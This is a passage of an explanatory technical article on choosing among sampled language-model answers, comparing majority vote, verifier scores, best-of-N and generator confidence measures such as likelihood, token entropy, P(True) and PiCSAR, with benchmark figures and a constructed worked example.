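# Combining a verifier's scores with a generator's own confidence to choose among candidate answers

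## The selection problem and the two kinds of evidence

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually drawing each token at random from a probability distribution over possible continuations. Eight attempts at the same question may therefore follow eight different lines of reasoning, only some of which reach the right answer. Developers use this variation by sampling many outputs and returning one. The model that produces the outputs is the *generator*, and each output, including its reasoning and final answer, is a *candidate*. Choosing among the candidates is the hard part, because there is no answer key outside a benchmark.

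Two kinds of evidence can help choose among candidate answers. The first is the generator's own confidence, measured by the probability it assigned to a candidate or by how often its candidates end in the same answer. The second is the score from a *verifier*, a model, usually trained separately, that judges whether a candidate is correct. The two often rank candidates differently. Researchers have proposed many ways of combining them, from multiplying the two scores to running tournaments among the candidates, and have tested whether a combination chooses better than the stronger signal alone.

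Both kinds of evidence took their present form in work on school mathematics. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, and trained verifiers for it. They sampled 100 candidates for each test problem and returned the one with the highest verifier score, which helped about as much as making the generator 30 times larger. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) used no verifier. They sampled 40 candidates and returned the most common final answer, a method they named self-consistency. Google's PaLM-540B scored 74.4% on GSM8K with this method, up from 56.5% with a single answer built from the most probable token at each step. Those generators are now obsolete, but the two selection rules remain the baselines for almost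 all later work.

### Why sample more than once

Suppose a generator answers a certain question correctly with probability $q$ on each independent try. At least one of $N$ tries then succeeds with probability $1-(1-q)^N$. For $q = 0.3$ and eight tries that is 94%. Averages over a set of questions give two standard measures:

$$\text{pass@1} = \mathbb{E}[q], \qquad \text{pass@}N = \mathbb{E}\left[1-(1-q)^N\right].$$

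Pass@N is an upper bound on the accuracy of any selection rule, since no rule can return an answer that the generator never produced. Experimenters often estimate it from a pool of more than $N$ candidates. If $n$ saved candidates include $c$ correct ones, a random subset of size $N$ contains at least one correct candidate with probability $1 - \binom{n-c}{N}/\binom{n}{N}$. *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026) estimates pass@N by averaging this probability over questions.

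Drawing more samples can greatly raise the best accuracy that selection could reach. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early study of repeated sampling, one open-weight model solved 15.9% of the software issues in SWE-bench Lite with one sample, and at least one of 250 samples solved 56%. Automatic tests identify a working fix in that setting. For tasks without such tests, the study found that the accuracy of selecting by majority vote or by verifier score stopped improving after several hundred samples.

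The room for better selection is the gap between how often a rule returns a correct answer and how often the pool contains one. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap for small open-weight generators of 4 to 12 billion parameters on mathematics problems, half of them altered versions of the originals. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (Hu, 2026) measured it for a 35-billion-parameter model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

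| Questions | Source | N | pass@1 | Majority vote | pass@N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | Agrawal and colleagues | 4 | 85.1% | 88.5% | 94.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition) | Agrawal and colleagues | 4 | 51.6% | 56.4% | 68.8% |
| JEEBench (engineering entrance exam) | Agrawal and colleagues | 4 | 20.5% | 24.0% | 41.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | Hu | 5 | 47.6% | 46.0% | 50.7% |

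On the three mathematics sets, voting captures less than half of the gain that a perfect choice among four samples would give. On GPQA-Diamond, the gap between a single candidate and a perfect choice among five is only three points, because all five candidates gave the same letter in 87.5% of the pools. Voting there scored slightly below the first candidate. With the same generator, the gap was 11.7 points on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, so it depends on the task. Agrawal and colleagues report a gap of only 2.1 points for larger models on GSM8K, so it also depends on the generator's strength.

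On harder tasks, the gap reappears for stronger models. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software issues, each with hidden tests. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026), a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano resolved 67.0% of the issues, and a perfect choice among eight runs would have resolved 79.0%. The paper's selection procedure resolved 76.4%, capturing 78% of the possible gain. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) pooled the runs of every system on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench V2, which tests command-line work, and found that at least one run succeeded on 98.9% of the tasks. On 50 olympiad-level problems in *Model Capability Dominates*, the best majority vote got 42 right, while pass@20 was about 45.5.

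More samples do not close the gap by themselves. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that going from 16 to 32 candidates on TriviaQA raised majority-vote accuracy from 76.8% to 77.1%, while the ceiling rose from 86.0% to 87.9%. The ceiling also flattens, as Sunkaraneni and colleagues found when doubling their pool from 8 runs to 16 added 0.2 points of pass@N. On a question where $q$ is zero, neither more samples from the same generator nor a better verifier helps.

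### The generator's own evidence

The most direct measure of a generator's confidence in a candidate is the *sequence likelihood*, the probability of producing exactly that text. For a question $x$ and a candidate $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$,

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}), \qquad \log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

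The generator already computes these token probabilities as it writes, so getting the likelihood takes almost no extra computation. Software works with the logarithm because the product is tiny. For example, 500 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give about $10^{-23}$. Each further token can only lower the product, which puts long candidates at a disadvantage. This is one reason many other confidence measures exist.

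A likelihood belongs to one particular text, whereas the user usually wants an answer. Many different derivations can end in "18", and the probability that the generator gives to 18 is the sum over all of them:

$$\pi(a \mid x) = \sum_{y \,:\, \text{answer}(y) = a} p(y \mid x).$$

We cannot enumerate every derivation, but we can estimate the sum by sampling. If $n_a$ of the $N$ candidates end in answer $a$, then $n_a$ is the *support* of $a$, and the *vote share* $n_a/N$ is an unbiased estimate of $\pi(a \mid x)$. The estimate is rough when $N$ is small. With eight candidates and a true probability of one half, the standard error is about 0.18. Here $\pi$ is the distribution the sampler actually used, so a higher temperature (a setting that flattens the token probabilities) or a cut-off on rare tokens changes both $\pi$ and the vote shares.

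An answer can thus collect a large vote share even if each text leading to it is improbable. Wang and colleagues built their method on this possibility. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, however varied, reach the same answer more often than mistaken ones do, because there are many ways to go wrong. Vote counts do help predict correctness. On a development set of GSM8K problems, Agrawal and colleagues found that a candidate's answer was correct 9.7% of the time when it had one vote out of four, 51.1% with two and 77.8% with three.

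The hypothesis fails whenever the generator's most probable answer is wrong, and more samples then make a correct result less likely. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) shows that if the correct answer is more probable than each wrong answer by at least $\Delta$, majority vote over $K$ candidates errs with probability at most $m e^{-K\Delta^2/2}$, where $m$ is the number of wrong answers that can occur. It also shows that if some wrong answer is more probable than the correct one by more than $\Delta$, the vote is correct with probability at most $e^{-K\Delta^2/2}$, which is about 0.02 for $\Delta = 0.2$ and $K = 200$. As the number of samples grows, voting becomes more likely to select the generator's most probable answer, whether or not it is correct. Its accuracy over a benchmark therefore settles at a limit fixed by the generator's own distribution, as a theorem in *Inference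 Scaling Laws* (2024) states.

### Kinds of verifier

The simplest verifier, an *outcome scorer* or outcome reward model, takes the question and a whole candidate and returns one number. Cobbe and colleagues trained theirs in a way that has become standard. They fine-tuned a generator, drew 100 candidates for each training problem, marked each candidate right or wrong only by its final answer, and trained a second model to predict the mark. The second model's output estimates the probability that the candidate is correct. The labels are known to be imperfect, because a candidate can reach the right number through faulty reasoning and still count as correct.

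Some scores are not meant as probabilities. *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) trains its outcome scorer with a loss that only rewards scoring correct candidates above incorrect ones. Such scores rank candidates, but a score of 0.8 need not mean that 80% of candidates with that score are correct. Best-of-N needs only a ranking, but rules that add or multiply scores depend on their size. For those rules, it matters whether the scores are *calibrated*, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often candidates are correct.

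A *process reward model* scores each step of the reasoning, and a formula combines the step scores into one number. Scorio, a software library of selection methods, offers the last score, the lowest, the product and the mean, among others. For example, step scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.95 give 0.95 by the last score, 0.75 by the mean, 0.4 by the minimum and 0.34 by the product. The minimum treats a proof as no better than its weakest step. Using the last score assumes that it already reflects any earlier mistake.

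Other verifiers write out their reasoning about a candidate before giving a verdict. According to *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025), these have outperformed plain scorers on tasks close to mathematics. They also use far more compute, as Montgomery and colleagues showed on problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. Generating 32 candidates with a 32-billion-parameter model took $2.0 \times 10^{16}$ arithmetic operations per problem, and scoring them with a 1.5-billion-parameter outcome scorer added 2%. One pass with Heimdall, a verifier that reasons at length, took $3.1 \times 10^{16}$, which is more than generating the candidates took and could have been used to generate more of them.

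A *pairwise judge* compares two candidates and says which is better. Comparison helps where separate scores are too coarse to split good candidates. When Kwok and colleagues asked a language model for whole-number scores on Terminal-Bench, 27% of comparisons ended in a tie. Their own verifier reads two candidates in one prompt and averages over the probabilities of all the possible score tokens, so that each candidate receives a fractional score $R$. The difference then becomes a probability of preference,

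$$P(y_i \text{ better than } y_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_i - R_j)}}.$$

Sunkaraneni and colleagues found the same problem with ties on GSM-Plus, a harder variant of GSM8K. As their pools grew from two candidates to eight, the share of questions on which several candidates tied for the top score rose from 56% to 93%. Selecting by separate scores recovered less and less of the available gain, while pairwise comparison continued to recover 77 to 80% of it. The drawback of pairwise comparison is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of candidates unless a tournament schedule limits it.

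### Majority vote and best-of-N

Write $a_i$ for the final answer of candidate $y_i$ and $r(y_i)$ for its verifier score. The two basic rules are

$$\hat a_{\text{vote}} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a] = \arg\max_a n_a, \qquad \hat a_{\text{best}} = a_{i^*} \ \text{ with } \ i^* = \arg\max_i r(y_i).$$

Majority vote needs only a plurality, so four votes out of ten can win. It counts only final answers, which means a careful derivation and a lucky guess carry the same weight, and a correct answer that appears once loses to any wrong answer that appears twice. It also works only when answers can match. As Hu points out, voting over raw code is of little use because two correct programs rarely match character for character.

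Best-of-N ignores support, the number of candidates that agree on an answer, so one candidate out of 100 can win against 99 that agree with each other if it has the highest score. This is an advantage when the verifier is perfect. *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) states that, with an imperfect verifier, best-of-N succeeds when the highest score among the correct candidates exceeds the highest score among the wrong ones. The maximum score in each group rises with the number of draws, and most draws on a hard question are wrong, so the wrong group has more chances to produce an extreme score. Cobbe and colleagues saw this effect in 2021, when the accuracy of best-of-N rose up to 400 candidates and then fell, which they attributed to wrong candidates that the verifier scored highly.

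Neither majority vote nor best-of-N is more accurate on every benchmark. With 32 candidates per question, Montgomery and colleagues got 66.6% on AIME 2025 from majority vote and 60.8% from best-of-N, against a pass@1 of 51.9%. On GPQA the two rules were almost level, at 63.5% and 63.9%. A verifier did much better than majority vote on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports that the verifier cut the selection error from 24.7% to 3.1%, counting only questions with both right and wrong candidates. The gain came from questions where correct candidates were in the minority, on which voting did no better than a random pick. When correct candidates were in the majority, voting was right more than 99% of the time and the verifier added nothing.

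A verifier is therefore most useful when it contradicts the vote, which is also when it has the most evidence against it. Agrawal and colleagues put the two on one scale. Let $\rho(v)$ be the odds that a candidate with $v$ votes is correct, and let $\Lambda$ be the probability that the verifier approves a correct candidate divided by the probability that it approves a wrong one. The verifier's approval justifies preferring an answer with $v_c$ votes to the leading answer with $v_m$ votes only if

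$$\Lambda > \frac{\rho(v_m)}{\rho(v_c)}.$$

The success rates above give odds of 3.5 for an answer with three of the four votes and 0.11 for an answer with one, so overturning a three-to-one split takes a $\Lambda$ of about 32. Breaking a two-to-two tie takes any $\Lambda$ above 1. When the generators checked their own candidates on GSM8K, their approval had a $\Lambda$ of 1.6, enough only to break a tie. Approval from a much larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, had a $\Lambda$ of 47.5. That is well above the threshold for most splits, but three-to-one is a close case because a second estimate, from the full set of GSM8K candidates, put its threshold at 51.9. The larger model overturned 14 three-to-one splits, and 10 of these changes turned a wrong answer into a right one while 2 turned a right answer into a wrong one.

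### An example with eight candidates

Both rules can fail on the same pool, as in this small constructed example. Eight distinct candidates end in three different answers, of which A is correct. The likelihoods are on a relative scale because the true values would be too small to read easily for all but very short texts.

| Candidate | Final answer | Verifier score | Relative likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
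| 1 | A (correct) | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| 2 | A (correct) | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 3 | A (correct) | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| 4 | B | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 5 | B | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| 6 | B | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 7 | B | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| 8 | C | 0.95 | 0.02 |

Majority vote returns B, which has four candidates against three for A and one for C. Likelihood also selects B, both by the single most probable candidate (0.10) and by the total over each answer's candidates (0.34 for B, 0.15 for A and 0.02 for C). Best-of-N returns C because candidate 8 has the highest score, 0.95. All of these choices are wrong. Answer A comes second on every measure these rules use, with one vote fewer than B and a best score 0.15 below C's, but it is the only answer with several candidates that all score highly. The numbers are invented to make the rules disagree and don't show how often real pools look like this.

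## Ways to measure the generator's confidence

The example above used likelihood as the measure of the generator's confidence. Several other measures exist, and they can rank the same candidates differently. A selection rule compares candidate answers to the same question, so a useful measure must be higher for that question's right answers than for its wrong ones.

A confidence measure can be well calibrated and still not help choose among candidate answers. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) imagine a generator that gets 95% of its answers right on easy questions and 5% on hard ones. A measure that gives 0.95 to every answer on an easy question and 0.05 to every answer on a hard one is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot choose between two candidates for the same question. They therefore propose *within-question discrimination*,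 which considers every pair of one correct and one incorrect candidate for the same question and measures how often the correct one has the higher confidence, with 50% expected from guessing.

### Likelihood and length

The disadvantage that summed log-likelihood gives to long candidates can be large. Suppose one candidate has 200 tokens with a probability of 0.90 each, and another has 400 tokens with a probability of 0.94 each. Their log-likelihoods are

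$$200 \ln 0.90 = -21.1, \qquad 400 \ln 0.94 = -24.8.$$

The generator was more confident at every token of the longer candidate, yet that candidate's likelihood is about 40 times lower.

Preferring short candidates can help, because wrong candidates are often long. *PiCSAR* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 15,761 tokens on its wrong candidates for AIME 2025 and 5,651 on its right ones. Part of this gap probably exists because hard questions tend to produce both longer reasoning and more errors, so the gap between candidates for the same question may be smaller.

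The usual correction divides the sum by the number of tokens:

$$\ell(y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The exponential $e^{\ell(y)}$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so the longer candidate above now scores higher, at 0.94 to 0.90. However, routine text can raise this average. A candidate with 20 difficult tokens at probability 0.3 and 180 routine tokens at 0.98 has a geometric mean of 0.87. If the generator adds 200 more routine tokens, for instance by restating its result, the mean rises to 0.92, although the difficult tokens are no more probable.

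*Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers* (2026) found that when a larger model scored a smaller generator's work, longer reasoning steps tended to get higher log-probabilities, even after dividing by length. Comparing chunks of equal length removed this bias. When a 32-billion-parameter model's likelihoods were used to choose among whole candidates from a 1.5-billion-parameter generator, accuracy on the MATH benchmark fell from 55.8% to 52.6% as the number of candidates grew.

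The generator's own likelihood can behave the same way. Leang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B choose among its candidates for GPQA-Diamond by the likelihood of their reasoning. As the number of candidates grew from 6 to 32, accuracy fell from 22.1% to 18.4% with division by length, but rose from 29.1% to 32.5% with the plain sum. For Gemma-2-9B on MATH-500, however, the two versions stayed within a point of each other.

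### The spread of the token distribution

Likelihood looks only at the token that the generator drew. Other measures use the probabilities of the alternatives as well. If $p_{tj}$ is the probability of the $j$-th most likely token at position $t$, the entropy and the *token confidence* are

$$H_t = -\sum_j p_{tj} \log p_{tj}, \qquad C_t = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p_{tj}.$$

Low entropy means that a few tokens hold most of the probability. Token confidence is then high, because the other top $k$ tokens have very low probabilities. For example, top-three probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.11 and a confidence of 3.08, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.09 and 1.11. *Self-certainty* measures how far the distribution is from uniform. Scorio approximates it by rescaling the top $k$ probabilities to sum to one, computing $C_t$ from them and subtracting $\log k$.

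These measures need no extra generation, but the software must return several log-probabilities for every token. A small $k$ seems to be enough. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (Kong, Hui and colleagues, 2026) used the five most likely tokens, which held 93.9% of the probability for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on programming problems.

An average over thousands of tokens can hide a short stretch where the reasoning broke down. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore averages $C_t$ over sliding windows of up to 2,048 tokens. Its method, DeepConf, scores a candidate by its least confident window, by the mean of its lowest 10% of windows, or by its last 2,048 tokens. It then weights each candidate's vote by its score, and can discard low-scoring candidates before the vote.

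The experiments drew 512 candidates at a time from a pool of 4,096 per question and repeated each test 64 times. Weighting the votes by average confidence changed the accuracy of majority vote by at most 0.4 points across 14 combinations of generator and benchmark. This may be because the confidences were too similar to change which answer won. If all confidences lie between 9 and 10, for example, no candidate's vote can count for more than 1.11 times another's, which is too little to overturn a vote of 300 to 212.

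Discarding candidates had a much larger effect. The table gives the accuracy when the vote counted only the 10% of candidates with the most confident endings.

| Generator | Questions | Majority vote | Top 10% only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2025 | 82.3% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 80.1% | 80.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | AIME 2025 | 97.0% | 99.9% |
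| gpt-oss-120b | HMMT 2025 | 92.9% | 88.9% |

HMMT is the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. Fu and colleagues attribute losses like the one in the last row to overconfidence in wrong answers and suggest discarding only the bottom 10% when this is a risk.

DeepConf can also save computation by stopping candidates early. It completes 16 candidates, sets a threshold from their least confident windows, and abandons any later candidate whose confidence falls below it. Sampling ends when one answer holds 95% of the vote weight. The strict version cut the number of generated tokens by 44 to 85% on four mathematics competitions. Compared with majority vote, its accuracy ranged from 0.9 points lower to 7.8 points higher.

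Strict filtering needs a large pool, since keeping 10% leaves about 51 votes from 512 candidates but only 13 from 128. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested similar measures with 128 candidates per question. These measures barely changed the majority vote except under 10% filtering, which performed worse than in the original experiments.

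### Confidence on hard problems

Picking the single most confident candidate is riskier than using confidence to weight votes. Kong and colleagues generated 256 candidates per question and tested different measures for choosing one candidate from random subsets of 64. Choosing by self-certainty scored below pass@1, the expected accuracy of a random pick, in seven of eight combinations of generator and benchmark. On HMMT, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy fell from 76.5% to 68.0%. These results contrast with Scorio's documentation, which describes self-certainty as ranking candidates as well as a trained verifier.

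The failures come mainly from hard problems. Over all LiveCodeBench problems, gpt-oss-120b was more confident in its right candidates than in its wrong ones. But on problems that it solved less than 20% of the time, its average confidence was higher for wrong candidates (9.03) than for right ones (8.79). The wrong candidates also had more extreme values, which are the ones selected by a rule that takes the maximum.

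The proposed remedy, *consilience*, rewards confidence at the end of the reasoning and penalises it at the beginning:

$$S = C_{\text{final}} - \alpha\, C_{\text{initial}}.$$

Here the two terms are the average token confidence over the last 20% and the first 20% of the text, after skipping the opening 5%, and $\alpha = 3$. Kong and colleagues argue that low initial confidence reflects several possible approaches to a problem, while high initial confidence can mean that the generator has settled on one too soon. They chose the settings using one generator and one benchmark before testing the others. On hard LiveCodeBench problems, a random correct candidate had a higher consilience score than a random wrong one 61 to 62% of the time, compared with 47 to 50% for average confidence. When applied only to the reasoning, consilience raised gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on LiveCodeBench from 65.7% to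 69.7%. These gains matter most for code, where voting is rarely possible.

Where voting is possible, there is much less left to gain. Kong and colleagues also used a form of Borda voting that gives each candidate a vote of $(N - R + 1)^p$, where $R$ is its rank by consilience. Setting $p = 0$ gives plain majority vote, and larger values give more weight to the highest-ranked candidates.

| Questions | Generator | pass@1 | Majority vote | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 4$ |
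|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT 2025 | gpt-oss-20b | 76.6% | 92.7% | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| HMMT 2025 | Qwen3-Next-80B | 52.5% | 57.0% | 57.7% | 57.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | gpt-oss-20b | 71.7% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 89.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Qwen3-Next-80B | 60.5% | 68.0% | 68.6% | 67.6% |
| AIME 2025 | gpt-oss-20b | 93.0% | 96.7% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-Next-80B | 69.4% | 76.0% | 75.7% | 82.7% |

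With $p = 0.5$, the result stays within 0.7 points of majority vote. The one large gain, 6.7 points on AIME with $p = 4$, amounts to two questions out of 30, and the same exponent lowers gpt-oss-20b's HMMT score by six points. No exponent is best in every row, so someone choosing one without the answer key could not count on getting each row's best figure.

### The likelihood of the final answer

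The probability of the final answer given the reasoning avoids most of the length problem, because final answers are short. Write a candidate as reasoning $z$ followed by answer $a$. PiCSAR adds the log-probabilities of the two parts:

$$\text{PiCSAR}(z, a) = \log p(z \mid x) + \log p(a \mid x, z, c),$$

where $c$ is a fixed instruction to give the final answer. The instruction makes the probabilities of different answers easier to compare. The second term requires the model to read each candidate once more, but not to write anything new. Its weakness is that it measures how clearly the answer follows from the reasoning, so a clear derivation from a false premise can still score well.

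The two terms differ greatly in size. For Llama-3.1-70B on MATH-500, the reasoning term averaged −39.9 for correct candidates and −53.7 for incorrect ones, while the answer term averaged −0.4 and −1.5. The reasoning term therefore determines the outcome of most comparisons, and the sum retains much of the bias toward short candidates.

Leang and colleagues tested PiCSAR with six candidates per question. With a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it reached 61.1% on AIME 2024, compared with 57.8% for reasoning likelihood alone, 50.0% for answer likelihood alone and 47.8% for majority vote. Pass@6 was 72.2%. Across three reasoning models and seven benchmarks, PiCSAR beat majority vote in 19 of 21 comparisons. Majority vote was a weak baseline here, because six votes often tie and the experiment broke ties at random. On AIME 2024 it scored below the average single candidate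 (49.4%).

Averaged over four generators on MATH-500, PiCSAR scored 64.5%, while best-of-N with two trained reward models, used separately, scored 65.0% and 65.7%. The generator's own probabilities did nearly as well as a separate scorer, but these figures don't show whether using both would do better.

The paper also tests a version that divides the reasoning term by its length, but neither version is consistently better. That comparison needs caution because it includes an impossible result, an accuracy of 89.7% for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, which is higher than the pass@6 of 84.0%.

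Long reasoning seems to weaken reasoning likelihood as a sign of correctness more than it weakens answer likelihood. On MATH-500, turning on Qwen3-8B's optional extended thinking phase reduced the gap in reasoning likelihood between right and wrong candidates from 0.52 to 0.30 standard deviations. The gap in answer likelihood hardly changed, from 0.54 to 0.56. Because the comparison used the same model in both modes, it shows an effect of the longer text. It doesn't show how reinforcement learning, which developers often use to train models to reason at length, affects confidence.

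### Asking the generator

A generator can also rate its own candidates. One method asks for a number from 0 to 100. Another, called *P(True)*, asks for a verdict of 1 (correct) or 0 (incorrect) and uses the probability of the token "1" instead of the verdict itself:

$$c(y) = p(\text{“1”} \mid x, y, e),$$

where $e$ is the request for a rating. If the software has kept its intermediate results for the candidate, the rating costs about 20 tokens of reading and one of writing. The generator then acts as its own verifier and may miss the same mistakes that it made while solving the problem.

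Taubenfeld and colleagues built these ratings into a weighted vote called *confidence-informed self-consistency*. It converts the confidences $c_1, \dots, c_N$ into weights and chooses the answer with the largest total:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{c_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{c_j/\tau}}, \qquad \hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i \,:\, a_i = a} w_i.$$

A very large $\tau$ makes the weights equal, which gives majority vote, and a very small $\tau$ selects the single most confident candidate. The experimenters tuned $\tau$ for each combination of generator and confidence measure, using 10% of the questions. They tested nine open-weight models with 2 to 123 billion parameters on four benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The table gives averages for ten candidates per question. The last column is the reduction in the number of candidates needed to match the accuracy of majority vote.

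| Measure | Calibration error | Within-question discrimination | Relative accuracy gain | Candidates saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated verdict, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 0.2% | 10% |
| Stated number, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 0.4% | 30% |
| Length-normalised likelihood | 0.090 | 59.0% | 0.8% | 31% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 1.1% | 46% |

Of the four measures, the stated verdict had the lowest calibration error but helped the vote least. Ranking the measures by within-question discrimination gave the same order as ranking them by how much they helped the vote. The accuracy gains are small, since a relative gain of 1.1% would raise a vote's accuracy from 70.0% to 70.8%. The savings in candidates look much larger because majority vote improves slowly as candidates are added. It needed 18.6 candidates on average to match a vote over ten candidates weighted by P(True).

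The conversion into weights also matters. Using the raw P(True) values as weights reduced the saving from 46% to 32%. Weighting votes by likelihood had little success in the original self-consistency paper. Taubenfeld and colleagues attribute this to scores too similar to affect the vote, a problem that a small $\tau$ corrects by spreading the weights apart.

### When token probabilities are not available

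Some providers return only text, which rules out likelihood, entropy and P(True). Vote share still works when candidates can give matching answers, and it needs no extra model calls. The generator can also state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, which in the experiments above saved about as many candidates as length-normalised likelihood did.

Another model can supply some of the missing probabilities by reading the finished text. Leang and colleagues replaced the generator with other models, some much smaller, when computing the answer term of PiCSAR, and accuracy stayed about the same. They still took the reasoning term from the generator, so the experiment does not test generators that release no probabilities. A provider that returns probabilities for only the few most likely tokens at each position is less of a problem, since the confidence measures work with as few as five.

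### Which measure suits which rule

When a confidence measure is multiplied by a verifier score, the measure's scale decides how much influence each signal has. The natural logarithms of verifier scores of 0.9 and 0.5 differ by about 0.6. Summed log-likelihoods often differ by 10 or more, so they would outweigh the verifier score. Length-normalised values such as 0.94 and 0.90 differ by only 0.04 in logarithms and would hardly affect the result. PiCSAR's answer term is closest to the verifier's scale, with an average gap of about 1 between right and wrong candidates for Llama-3.1-70B. Summed log-likelihoods and length-normalised values need a weight.

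A weighted vote needs positive weights that differ enough within a question, and P(True) with a tuned $\tau$ has the best evidence there. Raw likelihood is a poor choice because the sampling already favours probable candidates. If each candidate also votes with its likelihood, the expected total for answer $a$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i \,:\, a_i = a} p(y_i \mid x)\Big] = N \sum_{y \,:\, \text{answer}(y) = a} p(y \mid x)^2.$$

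Squaring the candidates' probabilities lets a few short, probable candidates outweigh an answer that many improbable derivations support. Vote share should not be used as an additional weight either, because summing over candidates already accounts for how many support each answer.

Filters and votes by rank use only the order of the candidates, so the scale of the measure does not matter. DeepConf's window scores suit filters on large pools, and consilience suits choosing a single program or text when voting isn't possible. Rules with fitted weights can combine several measures, including vote share, because the fitting sets their relative scales. Fitting the weights requires questions with known answers, which should resemble the questions the rule will be used on.

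## Multiplying a candidate's likelihood by its verifier score

The simplest way to combine the generator's likelihood $p(y \mid x)$ with a verifier's score is to multiply them. If $r(y)$ is the verifier's estimate of the probability that candidate $y$ is correct, the *product score* of $y$ is $p(y \mid x)\,r(y)$. This product is not quite the right quantity for choosing among candidates, though it looks natural because both factors are probabilities.

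### What the product measures

The definition of conditional probability gives

$$p(y \mid x)\,\Pr(\text{correct} \mid x, y) = \Pr(\text{the generator writes } y \text{ and } y \text{ is correct} \mid x).$$

The product is therefore the chance that a fresh run of the generator yields exactly this text and that the text is correct. A selection rule chooses among candidates that already exist, so only the chance that each one is correct matters. Suppose one candidate has a likelihood of 0.02 and a 90% chance of being correct, while another has a likelihood of 0.10 and a 30% chance. Their products are 0.018 and 0.030, so ranking by the product puts the second candidate first, even though it is probably wrong.

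The main objection to the product is that if a verifier gave the true probability of correctness in light of everything known about a candidate, including its likelihood, then choosing the highest score would be the best possible rule, and multiplying by the likelihood could only make the choice worse. This objection applies in full only if the verifier is calibrated and has also missed no useful evidence. Calibration alone is not enough, as the earlier example of easy and hard questions showed.

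For any other verifier, Bayes' rule shows what the likelihood can add. Write $\ell$ for $\log p(y \mid x)$ and $f$ for the density of $\ell$ among candidates with a given score. Then

$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{correct} \mid r, \ell)}{\Pr(\text{wrong} \mid r, \ell)} = \log\frac{\Pr(\text{correct} \mid r)}{\Pr(\text{wrong} \mid r)} + \log\frac{f(\ell \mid \text{correct}, r)}{f(\ell \mid \text{wrong}, r)}.$$

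The first term on the right is the evidence from the score. The second is a correction from the likelihood, which is zero if correct and incorrect candidates with the same score have the same distribution of likelihoods. Using the plain product amounts to assuming that this correction equals $\ell$, which there is no reason to expect. In the Llama-3.1-70B results above, the log-likelihood of the reasoning averaged 13.8 higher for correct candidates than for incorrect ones. If both groups followed normal distributions with a standard deviation of 30 (an assumed figure), the correction would be linear in $\ell$ with a slope of $13.8/30^2 \approx 0.015$, so a sensible weight for the log-likelihood would be about 0.015 rather than the 1 used in the plain product.

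The likelihood has a second use when several candidates end in the same answer. Adding up their products over every possible derivation gives

$$\sum_{y \,:\, \text{answer}(y) = a} p(y \mid x)\, r(y) = \pi(a \mid x)\, \bar r(a),$$

where $\pi(a \mid x)$ is the generator's total probability for answer $a$ and $\bar r(a)$ is the average verifier score of its derivations, weighted by likelihood. Averaging reduces the effect of one mistaken high score. A perfect judge of final answers would not need it, because all derivations of the same answer are right or wrong together and would get the same score.

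In the constructed example with eight candidates, the pooled product is the first rule so far to choose the correct answer.

| Final answer | Total likelihood | Average score | Pooled product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.15 | 0.757 | 0.1135 |
| B | 0.34 | 0.301 | 0.1025 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.950 | 0.0190 |

Answer B loses because its scores are low, and C loses because the generator hardly ever produces it. A beats B by only about 11%, so the result depends on how much weight the likelihood gets.

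### Weighted products in speech, parsing and translation

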